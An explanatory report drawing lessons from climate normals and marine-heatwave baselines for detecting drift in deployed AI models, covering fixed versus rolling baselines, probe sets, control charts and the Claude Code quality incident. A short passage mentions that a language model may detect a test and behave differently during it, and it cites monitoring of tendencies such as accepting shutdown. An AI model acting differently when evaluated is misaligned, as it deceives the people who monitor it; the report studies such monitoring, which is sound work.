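# Fixed Reference Periods and Rolling Baselines for Detecting Drift in Deployed AI Models: Lessons from Climate Normals

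## Climate normals, baselines and what it means for a model's outputs to shift

A climate normal is the average of a weather variable, such as July temperature at one place, over a long period, usually thirty years. Meteorologists use normals as baselines, subtracting the normal from a new observation to get the anomaly. People who monitor deployed AI models similarly compare a score, such as the share of coding tasks a model completes, with scores from earlier weeks or months. In both fields, the size of the anomaly, and sometimes its sign, depends on which past period is used as the baseline. Climatologists have long debated whether that period should stay fixed or move forward with time, and anyone checking whether a model's outputs have shifted faces the same choice.

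*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for thirty days. The chatbots scored the long-term effect of 40 US presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5. Two answers from Mistral's chatbot differed by 0.55 points on average when given on the same day and by 0.67 when given one day apart, so a day-to-day gap of that size was ordinary. Answers 25 days apart differed by about 1.0, though a thirty-day record holds only five pairs of days that far apart (days 1 to 5 against days 26 to 30), and Mistral's chat interface changed in the middle of the month. The shift is clear when the last few days are compared with the first days of the month, but a comparison with the days just before them would have shown little unusual.

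A slow decline produces the same split over a longer span. Suppose a model passes 60% of 1,000 test tasks in the month of its release and loses one percentage point every month after that. Twelve months later it passes 48%, down from 49% the month before. On a test of that size, a one-point drop could easily be chance, but the twelve-point drop since release is too large to explain that way. So 48% is normal compared with the previous month and abnormal compared with the release month, and both readings are correct because they cover different periods.

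### How the thirty-year normal came about

According to *The Role of Climatological Normals in a Changing Climate* (Trewin, 2007), the word "normal" entered the meteorological literature in 1840. It gained formal standing in 1872, when the International Meteorological Committee resolved to compile averages over a uniform period so that stations could be compared with one another. Normals were later used to compare the present with the past.

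In 1935 a conference in Warsaw recommended the years 1901–1930 as the worldwide standard. Countries then had to produce a new set of normals every thirty years, which gave 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. The choice of thirty had little theory behind it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, explains in its *Guidelines on the Calculation of Climate Normals* that thirty years became standard "mainly because only 30 years of data were available" at the time (WMO, 2017). Statistics textbooks also give thirty as a rule-of-thumb sample size, but nothing about the atmosphere makes thirty years a special length. There is also no reason for thirty days, or thirty of any other unit, to suit a language model.

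The early normals rested on a belief that climate is essentially constant over decades and centuries. If that were true, differences between periods would be sampling error, and a long enough average would settle on the true value. The belief lasted well into the twentieth century. In 1956, WMO recommended that countries use the most recent thirty-year period whose final year ended in zero, then 1921–1950, partly because meteorologists had learned more about long fluctuations. But its formal regulations kept the non-overlapping periods, and in 1967 a working group still described most large-scale fluctuations as oscillations around a long-term average. Trewin doubted this, arguing that even apart from any human-caused warming, the climate may have no steady state to converge on, only fluctuations on many timescales.

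By the 2010s, the two rules had left weather services using different baselines. The official period, 1961–1990, was due to stand until 2021, but some services had already moved to newer ones on their own. Doyle, in *Global warming requires a more frequent rethink of normal weather*, reported WMO's complaint that this made comparisons inconsistent. In 2015 the World Meteorological Congress redefined the standard normal as the most recent thirty-year period whose final year ends in zero, so 1991–2020 replaces 1981–2010 and overlaps it by twenty years. The Congress kept 1961–1990 for long-term assessments of climate change, and WMO has since asked its members for their 1991–2020 figures.

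### Two uses of a normal, and the assumption that joins them

People use a climate normal both as a benchmark, to judge whether this July was warm, and as a prediction, as when a builder or a power company takes it as the weather to expect. The difficulty, according to Arguez and Vose (2011) in *The Definition of the Standard WMO Climate Normal*, is that meteorologists calculate normals from the past while users apply them to the future. Using a normal as a prediction works only if the future resembles the past.

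The technical name for the resemblance is weak stationarity. A series x(t) is weakly stationary when its mean is the same at every time, and when the covariance of two observations depends only on the gap between them:

E[x(t)] = μ for every t, and Cov(x(t), x(t + h)) = γ(h)

Under this assumption, every sufficiently long window estimates the same μ. Baselines from 1961–1990 and 1991–2020 would agree apart from sampling error, one number would do both jobs, and there would be little reason to update it. A lasting trend or jump breaks the assumption. The windows then estimate different values, and changing the baseline changes what an anomaly means. Argüez gives an example in *Alternative Climate Normals*: a reading of 83°F is always 2°F above a fixed normal of 81°F, but if the normal moves, 83°F can be above normal one year and below normal the next. WMO now keeps two baselines because the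 two jobs conflict.

An anomaly is the current value minus the baseline value. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of a deployed model's outputs, whatever its cause. A temporary change produces an anomaly but is not drift. For example, on six days in September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave Vasilyev a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its scores changed on exactly those days, then returned to their previous level.

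Writers on AI do not all use "drift" this way. Vasilyev measures it as the average absolute difference between answers a given number of days apart, which is above zero even for a model that nobody has changed, because answers vary from run to run. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the word more narrowly to mean a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests or to accept being shut down. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven such tendencies, the overall score did not move while two of them shifted, so a series of overall scores can look stationary even when some of its components are not.

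### One equation for fixed and rolling baselines

Arguez and Vose write the climate normal as one case of a general formula:

y(t₀ + kΔt) = Σ w(i) · x(i), where i runs from t₀ + kΔt − N + 1 to t₀ + kΔt

Here x(i) is the observation for year i, w(i) is the weight on that year, N is the number of years in the window, t₀ is a reference year, Δt is the time between updates, the integer k counts the updates, and y is the resulting normal. The standard WMO normal has N = 30, equal weights of 1/30, Δt = 10 years and a reference year that ends in zero. With t₀ = 2000, the formula gives the plain average of 1971–2000 for k = 0 and of 1981–2010 for k = 1.

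Five attributes define the standard normal, and Arguez and Vose argue that every alternative comes from changing at least one of them:

- It is an average over time. A median would also serve, and so would a fitted line. One proposal for US temperatures uses a flat line up to 1975 and a sloping one afterwards.
- The average is unweighted, so 1971 counts for as much as 2000. Where there is a trend, heavier weights on recent years may be better.
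- The window is thirty consecutive years. Energy companies in the United States often prefer ten, fifteen or twenty.
- The filter is causal, which means that it takes in only past and current values. The price is delay: an average over 1971–2000 best describes the mid-1980s. Adding forecasts to the window would centre it on the present, at the cost of forecast errors.
- The update comes once a decade. Setting Δt to one year gives an annual update.

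Each normal stays in force until the next update, so the average for 1981–2010 was still the official figure in 2019. Both of the disputed baselines are special cases of this scheme. A fixed reference period keeps k at 0 permanently, while a rolling baseline sets Δt to one time step, so that the window moves with every observation. The periodically updated normal lies between them.

Model monitors already use the rolling setting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that queried 189 model endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a hosted model) every hour for more than four months. To find changes, the paper takes the running mean and standard deviation of a test statistic over 100 samples, so N = 100 and Δt = 1. Brown's charts in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* use an even shorter baseline. They show each day's pass rate for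 two coding agents as a candlestick, as in share-price charts, that opens at the previous day's value, so N = 1.

In monitoring, if the window includes today's observation, that observation becomes part of its own baseline. This multiplies its anomaly by (N − 1)/N, a reduction of about 3% for N = 30 and 14% for N = 7. Ending the window one step earlier avoids this.

For the declining model in the earlier example, a baseline fixed at the release month gives an anomaly of 48 − 60 = −12 points after twelve months. A rolling baseline of the previous three months is the average of 51, 50 and 49, which is 50, so the anomaly is −2. If the decline continues at the same pace for another year, the fixed anomaly will be −24 and the rolling anomaly will still be −2. The fixed anomaly measures how far the score has fallen since release, while the rolling anomaly is closer to a measure of how fast it is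 falling.

### Five types of baseline

Oceanographers have recently had a similar argument about marine heatwaves, which are prolonged periods of unusually warm sea. To identify one, they need a threshold, often the 90th percentile of past temperatures for that time of year, so they have to choose which past years to use. *Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into five types. The right-hand column below is an analogy and does not come from the paper.

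| Type | In the ocean, after Smith and colleagues | A counterpart for a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The reference period, such as 1982–2011, never changes | The model's first month in service |
| Detrended | Researchers remove the long-term trend, then apply a fixed baseline | The monitor subtracts a slow decline and looks for odd weeks around it |
| Shifting | The reference period keeps pace with the present, for example the preceding 30 years | A rolling baseline of the preceding 30 days |
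| Adaptation-adjusted | The threshold moves at the rate at which researchers assume a species adapts, for example 0.01°C a decade | A tolerance that moves as users and connected software get used to new behaviour |
| Periodically updated | A recent reference period stays fixed until the next scheduled update | A baseline that the monitor renews every quarter |

Detrended and shifting baselines are similar, and some authors use one name for both, but they handle variability differently. Detrending removes the slow change in the mean and leaves any change in the spread, while a shifting baseline absorbs both. If a model kept the same average score but became more erratic from day to day, a monitor with a detrended baseline would keep flagging extreme days. With a shifting baseline, the wider spread would soon count as normal.

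Smith and colleagues also distinguish the reference period, which sets the threshold, from the analysis period, over which researchers count events. A fixed baseline uses one reference period for the whole analysis, while a shifting baseline uses a new one for each year. Some of the disagreement has been about terminology. One group wanted to reserve "marine heatwave" for events measured against a shifting baseline and to call the rest "total heat exposure". Others, including Sen Gupta, replied that most existing studies use a fixed baseline, so the new usage would confuse readers and hide the link between heat and damage to marine life. Complaints that a model has "degraded" are similarly ambiguous when nobody states the period of comparison.

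### The station, the reading and the normal

For a deployed model, the nearest equivalent to a weather station is a named product or endpoint, with its settings, where someone takes measurements. The thermometer is the test and its grader, which may be a program or another AI model. The daily reading is the score from one day's run of the test. The normal is the average of past readings over a chosen window, and the climate is the model's behaviour as users experience it.

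According to WMO, a meteorologist can compare 2017 with 1981–2010 only if the site and instruments of 1981–2010 are representative of those in use in 2017. Data that meet this condition are homogeneous, meaning that changes in them reflect the climate and not the way it was observed. Moving the station, replacing the thermometer, redefining the observing day or putting up a building nearby can each spoil the comparison. WMO values consistency more than an ideal location. A thermometer on top of a cliff is poorly sited by official standards, but if it has been there for a hundred years, its record is probably usable.

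An unchanged name is weak evidence that the weather station or model behind it is unchanged. Some countries let a station keep its identifier after a substantial move, while others assign a new one after a small move. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) warns that the provider of a hosted model can replace the underlying model even when the user's code and input data stay the same. Even a version that the provider promises not to alter may behave differently later. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a Claude model under an identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot, and found that one component of the bias halved while a related component did not change. The paper attributes this to the software that serves the model, which also affects its answers and which users cannot hold constant even when the weights are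 fixed.

Some operators choose to let the system they test change. MarginLab runs a daily test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's stated rule, which is to use the latest release of the agent and the best current model. The results therefore track the product across versions. This is useful to the product's customers, but a drop in the results does not by itself show that any one model changed.

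### Probe sets and live traffic

A probe set is a fixed list of prompts that a monitor gives the model repeatedly. MarginLab's tasks, Vasilyev's 40 actions and Kaplan's questions, which come in six paraphrases each, are all probe sets. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the scores has to come from the model, the software around it, the grading or chance. The other kind of observation is live traffic, meaning the prompts that real users send and the replies they get. Live traffic covers what people actually do, but an overall rate can shift because of who is asking or what they ask, even if the model hasn't changed. In weather terms, a probe set resembles a thermometer in a standard shelter, while live traffic is more like a count of people who complain of the heat.

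The two can disagree, as they did over Claude Code in spring 2026. Users complained that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which hurt coding quality. It had undone all three changes by 20 April. At first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop from the instruction to write less.

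The bug shows why a probe set can miss what users notice, because a test that starts a fresh session for every task never leaves one idle for an hour. Anthropic called such sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison had eleven of them open when he read the explanation, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones (Willison, 2026). In a forum comment that frontpage reproduces, another user reported that Opus 4.6, then the current model, had got worse in daily work, while MarginLab's outside tracker showed its status as "Nominal". This does not prove the tracker wrong, since its tasks and the user's work were different samples of the agent's behaviour.

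Another weakness of probe sets is that a language model may detect a test and behave differently during it, whereas weather does not respond to being measured. Kaplan checked for this and found that the most test-like questions drifted no less than the others, but could not rule the effect out.

### Where the analogy is weak

Climatologists work with stations that last for decades, and WMO asks for data from at least 24 of the 30 years in a standard normal. Models do not stay in service long enough for a comparable baseline. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 into Claude Code in February 2026 and released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. By September Vasilyev was testing Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 followed soon after. A version that is current for ten weeks yields about seventy daily readings, so monitoring must use either a short baseline or one that spans several versions. Cost also shortens the record. *Token-Efficient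 Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions a project that ran benchmarks continuously on five hosted models and stopped after 40 days for this reason.

Climate and hosted models also change in different ways. Global temperature has risen gradually beneath large yearly swings, and much of the argument over normals concerns how to follow a trend. Hosted models often change in steps, when a provider switches something. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* detected 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.9 at Nebius. Some change is gradual, however. For the four chatbot configurations other than Mistral's, the difference between Vasilyev's answers grew slowly with the number of days between them, and was 0.06 to 0.14 points larger at 25 days apart than at one. When a temperature record jumps suddenly, climatologists usually suspect a moved station or a new instrument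 and adjust the data to remove the jump. The same adjustment to a model's record could erase the change that monitoring is meant to detect.

Researchers can sometimes run new tests on an old model, whereas climatologists cannot go back and measure the weather of 1975 with a modern thermometer. Kaplan worked with two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can download their parameters, and whoever keeps a copy can put new questions to the old model years later. This allows comparisons that do not rely on an archive of old scores.

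Recovery is less certain for hosted models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compared a configuration from June with a later attempt to restore it. The model used step-by-step reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in all runs under the restored configuration. The paper therefore treats the restored version as a newly specified condition, not a replication of the old one.

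## The case for a fixed reference period

If nobody can restore an earlier version of a hosted model, the scores recorded at the time are the main evidence of how it behaved. With a fixed reference period, some of those scores, such as the first month's, serve as the baseline for all later ones. Climatologists and oceanographers who favour fixed baselines argue that they keep anomalies comparable over time and keep gradual damage visible.

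### One meaning for every anomaly

With a fixed baseline B, the anomaly at time t is a(t) = x(t) − B, and B cancels when one anomaly is subtracted from another:

a(t₂) − a(t₁) = x(t₂) − x(t₁)

Anomalies of +0.4°C in 1995 and +0.9°C in 2020 therefore mean that 2020 was 0.5°C warmer. If the baseline moves from B₁ to B₂ in between, an extra term appears:

a(t₂) − a(t₁) = [x(t₂) − x(t₁)] − (B₂ − B₁)

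In a warming climate, B₂ is higher than B₁, so the extra term removes part of the warming. Readers who don't know about the update will underestimate the change.

WMO gives two practical reasons for keeping 1961–1990 as a benchmark. Scientists do not have to recalculate their anomaly datasets every ten years, and a year that was above average does not fall below it when the normals are updated, as the 83°F reading could in Argüez's example. Without a fixed benchmark, reports written before and after an update could contradict each other about the same year.

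Hobday, Oliver and colleagues (2018), in *Categorizing and Naming Marine Heatwaves*, recommended a fixed baseline for a similar reason. They grade heatwaves by severity, and updating the baseline would change the grades of past events. They accepted that a moving thirty-year baseline might suit someone who wants to know which events are unusual for their time.

### Damage and absolute temperature

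The oceanographers' main argument for a fixed reference period is that a shifting baseline can hide harm to marine life. If a coral cannot survive long in water above 28°C, water at 29°C will kill it even if the previous thirty years were also warm, unless the coral has adapted in the meantime. Alex Sen Gupta and colleagues made this argument in 2023, in response to a proposal by Amaya and colleagues to define marine heatwaves by a shifting baseline. They argued that once the long-term warming is subtracted, heatwaves seem to change little from decade to decade, even as the sea becomes more dangerous to the life in it.

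Smith and colleagues report that mass deaths of invertebrates, fish and seabirds have become more frequent, and that a snow crab fishery worth $150 million closed for the first time in 2022. Heatwave counts against a fixed baseline rise over the same period, but counts with the warming removed do not. The match between the fixed-baseline counts and the damage is only qualitative, and some of the increase in reported damage may come from more scientists looking for it. The physiological argument is stronger, because many species have temperature limits that change slowly. It also helps explain why 96 of the first 100 studies in a Google Scholar search on marine heatwaves used only a fixed baseline.

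Adaptation weakens the case for a fixed baseline for some species. Microbes can pass through a generation in hours and may adapt within weeks, so a baseline from decades ago overstates the risk to them. A community of species can also change as the most sensitive ones die or move away, until the old baseline describes the risk to organisms that are no longer there. Smith and colleagues still consider a fixed baseline the precautionary choice for predicting how populations will respond, because biologists know little about how fast most marine species adapt.

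People who build things have a similar reason to prefer a fixed reference. Researchers who study extreme sea levels use one because coastal structures must withstand rare floods for decades, and a sea wall stays the same height while the water rises. Software written around a model's behaviour at release also stays the same until somebody rewrites it, even if the model's behaviour changes.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

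In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly warned of what he called shifting baseline syndrome. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal, so a long decline looks small to everyone who lives through part of it.

In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) reviewed 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive the state of the environment. Of the 77 measures of perception in these studies, 64 showed a clear difference between older and younger people. In 55 of those 64 (86%), older people had the higher baseline, meaning they remembered a richer environment or noticed more deterioration. The pattern was strongest for depleted natural resources, mostly fish (22 of 23 measures), and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

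This is good evidence that the pattern is common, but it doesn't show how large the age difference is. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. The studies averaged 2 out of 5 for quality, and about four-fifths of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers. In fisheries research, where the idea began, studies that found no age difference may have gone unpublished.

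A rolling baseline has the same effect because it drops old readings as it adds new ones. If a monitor compares each day with the preceding 30 days, by day 61 the baseline contains no readings from the first 30 days. Users may have the same problem, although this is an inference from the environmental studies. People who start using a model in its second year have never seen how it behaved at release, so they cannot report a decline that happened before they arrived.

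### Measuring a model against its release

To use a fixed reference for a model, someone has to measure its behaviour at release in a form that allows later comparison. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose putting the same prompt to the model many times, each time in a new session. They group replies that mean the same thing and record the share p̂ᵢ of each answer. They can then compare two sets of shares by their total variation distance:

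D(p̂, q̂) = ½ Σ |p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ|

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. For monitoring, the paper offers either D(p̂ₜ, p̂₀), which compares the current measurement with the first, or D(p̂ₜ, p̂ₜ₋₁), which compares it with the previous one. It does not recommend one over the other.

The two are related, because the distance from release can never exceed the sum of the steps:

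D(p̂ₜ, p̂₀) ≤ D(p̂₁, p̂₀) + D(p̂₂, p̂₁) + … + D(p̂ₜ, p̂ₜ₋₁)

When every monthly change goes in the same direction, the distance from release equals the sum of the monthly distances. Suppose the model's most common answer loses two percentage points a month to one rival answer. Each monthly distance is 0.02, while the distance from release reaches 0.24 after a year. In an experiment with 50 runs per condition, Garcia-Lorite and Merino ignored differences of up to 0.06 in an answer's share as possible noise. By that rule, none of the monthly changes would count, but the change since release would count from the fourth month. In practice a monitor would need more than 50 runs, because with shares near 88%, the standard error of the difference between two samples of that size is about 0.065.

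Factories have long used fixed references in control charts, which plot measurements against upper and lower limits. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) describes the usual practice. In Phase I, engineers collect a reference sample while they believe the process is running properly, and use it to estimate the normal value. In Phase II, they compare new measurements with that value and investigate when one signals a problem. The simplest chart sets its limits at

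μ̂₀ ± k · σ̂₀

where μ̂₀ and σ̂₀ are the mean and standard deviation from Phase I, and k is often 3. Suppose a model's daily scores average 60% in its first month, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The limits are then 55.5% and 64.5%. A model that loses one point a month will cross the lower limit in the fifth month, when it reaches 55%.

The Phase I data should be separate from the data used to build the system. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) applies the two phases to a learned model of an industrial 3D-printing process and estimates the limit from a separate batch of data. Using the same batch to build the model and estimate the limit would make normal variation look too small and cause false alarms. Similarly, if a company adjusts its prompt until the chatbot does well on certain test questions, the scores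 on those questions are probably too high to serve as a baseline.

The theory of change detection also starts from a fixed reference. In the simplest version, which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, observations follow one distribution, F₀, until an unknown moment and another, F₁, afterwards. The goal is to raise an alarm soon after the change while raising few false alarms before it. This version does not apply if F₀ itself keeps changing.

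Some companies' tools already use a fixed reference. *PRISM* (2026) describes one for business chatbots that approves a prompt only after it has passed every test in a suite. The tool then reruns the suite daily and treats any new failure as drift, so the fixed reference is a perfect score. One weakness is that a single unlucky reply can look like drift. Another is that the tool responds to drift by writing a repaired prompt for the operator to deploy, after which the daily results are for a different product. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies a fixed reference to the grader as well, by having an AI judge rescore a set of items whose human labels never change.

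### Why the absolute rate matters to users

Suppose a medical assistant answers 100,000 questions a day, and 0.10% of its answers at release, or 100 a day, contain a dangerous error. If the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points every month, the assistant will give 220 dangerous answers a day after a year. A comparison with the previous month will show an increase of only 10 a day, but the harm to patients depends on all 220 dangerous answers.

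Garcia-Lorite and Merino define two measures that capture this. The first adds up the shares of all undesirable answers. The second is the expected loss, L = Σ p̂ᵢ · Cᵢ, which multiplies the share of each answer by its cost. Neither formula contains a baseline. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, go further and set a hard limit for each severe type of failure:

pₖ ≤ εₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of failure type k per request, and εₖ is the highest probability the operator may tolerate. A system that exceeds the limit is unacceptable however much money it saves. Abbas and colleagues also want the limit to hold separately for each affected group, because a safe average can hide a high failure rate in one group, such as speakers of a particular language. Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and choosing εₖ remains a value judgment.

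An absolute limit differs from a fixed baseline, but the two are easy to combine. If the rate at release was p₀, the current rate is within the limit ε exactly when its anomaly is at most ε − p₀. For the medical assistant, a limit of 0.15% always corresponds to an anomaly of +0.05 percentage points. With a rolling baseline, the corresponding anomaly changes whenever the baseline does.

Some harm comes from the change itself. A program that reads a model's replies may fail when their format changes, even if the new format is better. Users who have learned to check for a model's usual mistakes are a little like species that have adapted to warmer water, and a sudden new kind of mistake may hurt them more than a familiar one. For these harms, a recent baseline can be more useful than a fixed one.

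### Saturation and graded alarms

Opponents of fixed baselines point out that if a trend continues for long enough, nearly every observation becomes an anomaly, a problem known as saturation. Smith and colleagues illustrated it with simulated sea temperatures that warmed by 3°C over 200 years. They set the heatwave threshold so that 10% of days in 1982–2011 exceeded it. As the simulated sea warmed, more days exceeded the threshold and the sea approached a state of almost constant heatwave, in which the threshold no longer separates the days that need attention from the rest. Separate heatwaves also merge into longer ones, so the number of events can fall while conditions get worse.

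One reply is that a permanent alarm may be accurate, because an organism that cannot adapt really is in permanent danger. Another is to grade the alarm. Hobday and colleagues measure how far the temperature T is above the local average for the time of year, in units of the gap between that average and the 90th percentile:

s = (T − T_mean) / (T₉₀ − T_mean)

A heatwave is moderate (Category I) when s is between 1 and 2, strong (II) between 2 and 3, severe (III) between 3 and 4, and extreme (IV) above 4. If the average is 18°C and the 90th percentile is 19.5°C, the gap is 1.5°C. A temperature of 21.2°C is 3.2°C above average, so s is 3.2 / 1.5, or about 2.1, which makes the heatwave strong. Hobday and colleagues rejected categories defined by higher percentiles, such as the 95th and 98th, because percentiles stop at 100 and would saturate as well. Their scale has no upper end, so scientists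 can add Categories V and VI as the sea warms, although the lower categories can still saturate.

The grades correspond only loosely to damage. During the extreme heatwave off Western Australia in 2011, a dominant kelp disappeared from more than 100 km of coast. But after a moderate, eight-day heatwave in the Mediterranean in 1999, an average of 46% of the colonies of one coral species around Menorca were dead. During a severe heatwave in 2015, water off Santa Barbara was as much as 5.1°C warmer than normal, yet researchers found no strong effect on giant kelp. Hobday and colleagues suggest that the kelp there may be used to large swings in temperature.

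The same scale would work for a model's scores, with the sign reversed. If the first month averages 60% and its 10th percentile is 58%, the unit is two points. A fall to 55% gives s = 2.5, and a fall to 48% gives s = 6. A month of daily scores is a weak basis for that unit, since only about three of the thirty lie below the 10th percentile. The unit is also less meaningful for a model, because marine life may tolerate larger anomalies where the temperature normally varies more, but users have no reason to tolerate larger declines because a test is noisy. On a very precise test, a harmless fall of half a point could count as extreme. It would make more sense to base the levels on consequences, such as the failure rate at which the operator would warn users and the rate at which it would withdraw the model.

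Severity levels do not help much when the change is welcome. In simulations in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), fixed limits kept raising alarms about AI agents that were correctly learning from a changing environment. Severity levels would show how far these agents had moved from their starting point, but not that the change was appropriate.

### Probe sets that age or leak

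A permanent probe set can become outdated as the world and the users change, because its prompts stop resembling what people ask and some of its stored answers become wrong. Its prompts can also leak into the training data of a later model, which then scores well because it has seen the answers. Leakage is especially harmful with a fixed baseline, since a rise caused by memorised answers can cancel out a real decline.

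Testers usually guard against leakage by never publishing the probe set. They can run the prompts on a private computer if the model is open-weight, but they have to send them to the provider every time if it is hosted. Preventing leakage then depends on the provider's promise not to train on the prompts.

Renewing part of the set addresses both problems. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor that compares users' prompts with stored examples, and warns that a fixed set of examples will gradually stop matching real use. Users mark the monitor's alerts as right or wrong, and it uses their verdicts to propose a revised set. It tests the old and new sets side by side before adopting the revision. Abbas and colleagues similarly recommend checking each system update on both a permanent set of tests and a fresh one.

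Replacing test prompts makes scores harder to compare over time. If a tester replaces a random fifth of the prompts every quarter, about 41% of the originals remain after a year and 17% after two. A change in the score may come from the new prompts. A permanent core of prompts avoids this problem. With 200 permanent prompts and 50 new ones each quarter, only the 200 count towards the long-term anomaly, which makes its standard error about 12% larger than if all 250 did. Testers can use the new prompts to check whether the core is still reliable. If scores on the core rise while scores on new prompts of the same kind and difficulty do not, leakage is a likely reason.

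### When the starting period was itself poor

The first month of a record may be unrepresentative. Many studies of marine heatwaves begin their baseline in 1982 because satellite coverage begins then, yet Smith and colleagues note that temperature datasets disagree widely about the 1980s. A model's first month may include launch-day faults or unusually heavy demand. Even an ordinary month gives a baseline with some error. If daily scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 30-day average has a standard error of about 0.27 points. Any baseline error carries into every later anomaly, although it cancels when one anomaly is subtracted from another.

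Sometimes a model's performance starts to decline before anyone can set a baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this within single conversations, where performance fell from the first turn as the history grew, so the readings that should have defined normal behaviour already included the decline. Borrowing alarm thresholds from another model did not solve the problem. The paper set thresholds on GPT-4o-mini and applied them to test conversations with that early decline removed. One rule, which adds up small deviations over time, caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns.

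Supporters of a fixed reference can answer that it is meant only to measure change. A standard of good behaviour has to come from somewhere else. Garcia-Lorite and Merino allow the tester to replace the first measurement with an external benchmark, such as the correct answer. In one experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a borrower's finances and the rules for classifying risk. The correct answer was "medium", but with some wordings of the prompt the model often answered "high". If a bank used one of those prompts, the error would be part of its baseline. The distance from that baseline would stay near zero as long as the model kept making the mistake at the same rate, while the distance from the correct answer would equal the error rate from the first day.

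## The case for updated and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline shows how far conditions have moved since a given date, but it is a poor guide to what to expect now. Builders, power companies and seasonal forecasters need that guidance. Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends*, argued that thirty-year normals no longer provide it, even when weather services update them every decade. In many parts of the United States, average seasonal temperature or rainfall had changed over thirty years by one to three times the standard deviation of its year-to-year noise. A thirty-year average therefore described the climate at the midpoint of the period, which was already out of date.

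The 1991–2020 average is also out of date in Switzerland. The national weather service, MeteoSwiss, estimates that the country has warmed by almost 0.5°C per decade since the 1980s, and found that the climate of 2024 was about 1°C warmer than the 1991–2020 average. At that rate, the more than 18 years between the middle of that period and 2024 account for most of the difference. Anyone who treats the 1991–2020 average as today's climate will also underestimate how much the country has warmed since the nineteenth century.

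### Errors from noise and errors from delay

Livezey and colleagues treated each year's value as an expected value plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and assumed that the expected value changes linearly. An average of the last N years then has two sources of error, noise and delay.

Averaging N years reduces the variance of the noise from σ² to σ²/N, if each year's noise is independent of the others. In units of σ², this sampling error is 1/N.

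The delay matters because of the trend. The average of N points on a straight line equals the line's value at the midpoint, which lies (N − 1)/2 years before the last observation. If τ more years have passed since the window closed, the average is (N − 1)/2 + τ years out of date. With a trend of β per year, measured in units of σ, the squared error from the delay is β²[(N − 1)/2 + τ]². The total is

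ε = 1/N + β²[(N − 1)/2 + τ]²

A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the trend error. Suppose β = 0.05, a trend of half a standard deviation per decade. For a thirty-year window that has just closed, the sampling error is 1/30, or 0.03, and the trend error is 0.0025 × 14.5², or 0.53. The total is 0.56, nearly all of it from the trend. Ten years later, the same window's total error is 1.53.

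The best window is the one that minimises ε. When τ = 0, setting the derivative to zero gives N²(N − 1) = 2/β². For β = 0.05 the right-hand side is 800, so N is about 9.6 years and the error falls to 0.15. Livezey and colleagues give these figures for independent noise:

| Trend β, in σ per year | Error of a 30-year average when its window closes | Error of the same average ten years later | Best window when it closes, in years | Error of the best window |
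|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 27.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 17.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 13.4 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.53 | 9.6 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 2.14 | 6.04 | 6.2 | 0.23 |

They accept errors of up to 0.25, which corresponds to a typical error of half a standard deviation. This limit is a convention in statistical meteorology and is not based on users' costs. By that standard, a thirty-year average works well when the climate is barely changing. The American trends of one to three standard deviations in thirty years correspond to a β of about 0.03 to 0.10. At those rates, the thirty-year average is too old either immediately or soon after its release, because weather services need two or three years to publish it.

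The sampling error is larger when warm years tend to follow warm years. If g is the correlation between one year's noise and the next, the first term becomes (1 + g)/[1 + g + (N − 1)(1 − g)]. With g = 0.5, the sampling error of a thirty-year average rises from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best window for β = 0.05 lengthens to 12.5 years.

### The same calculation in days

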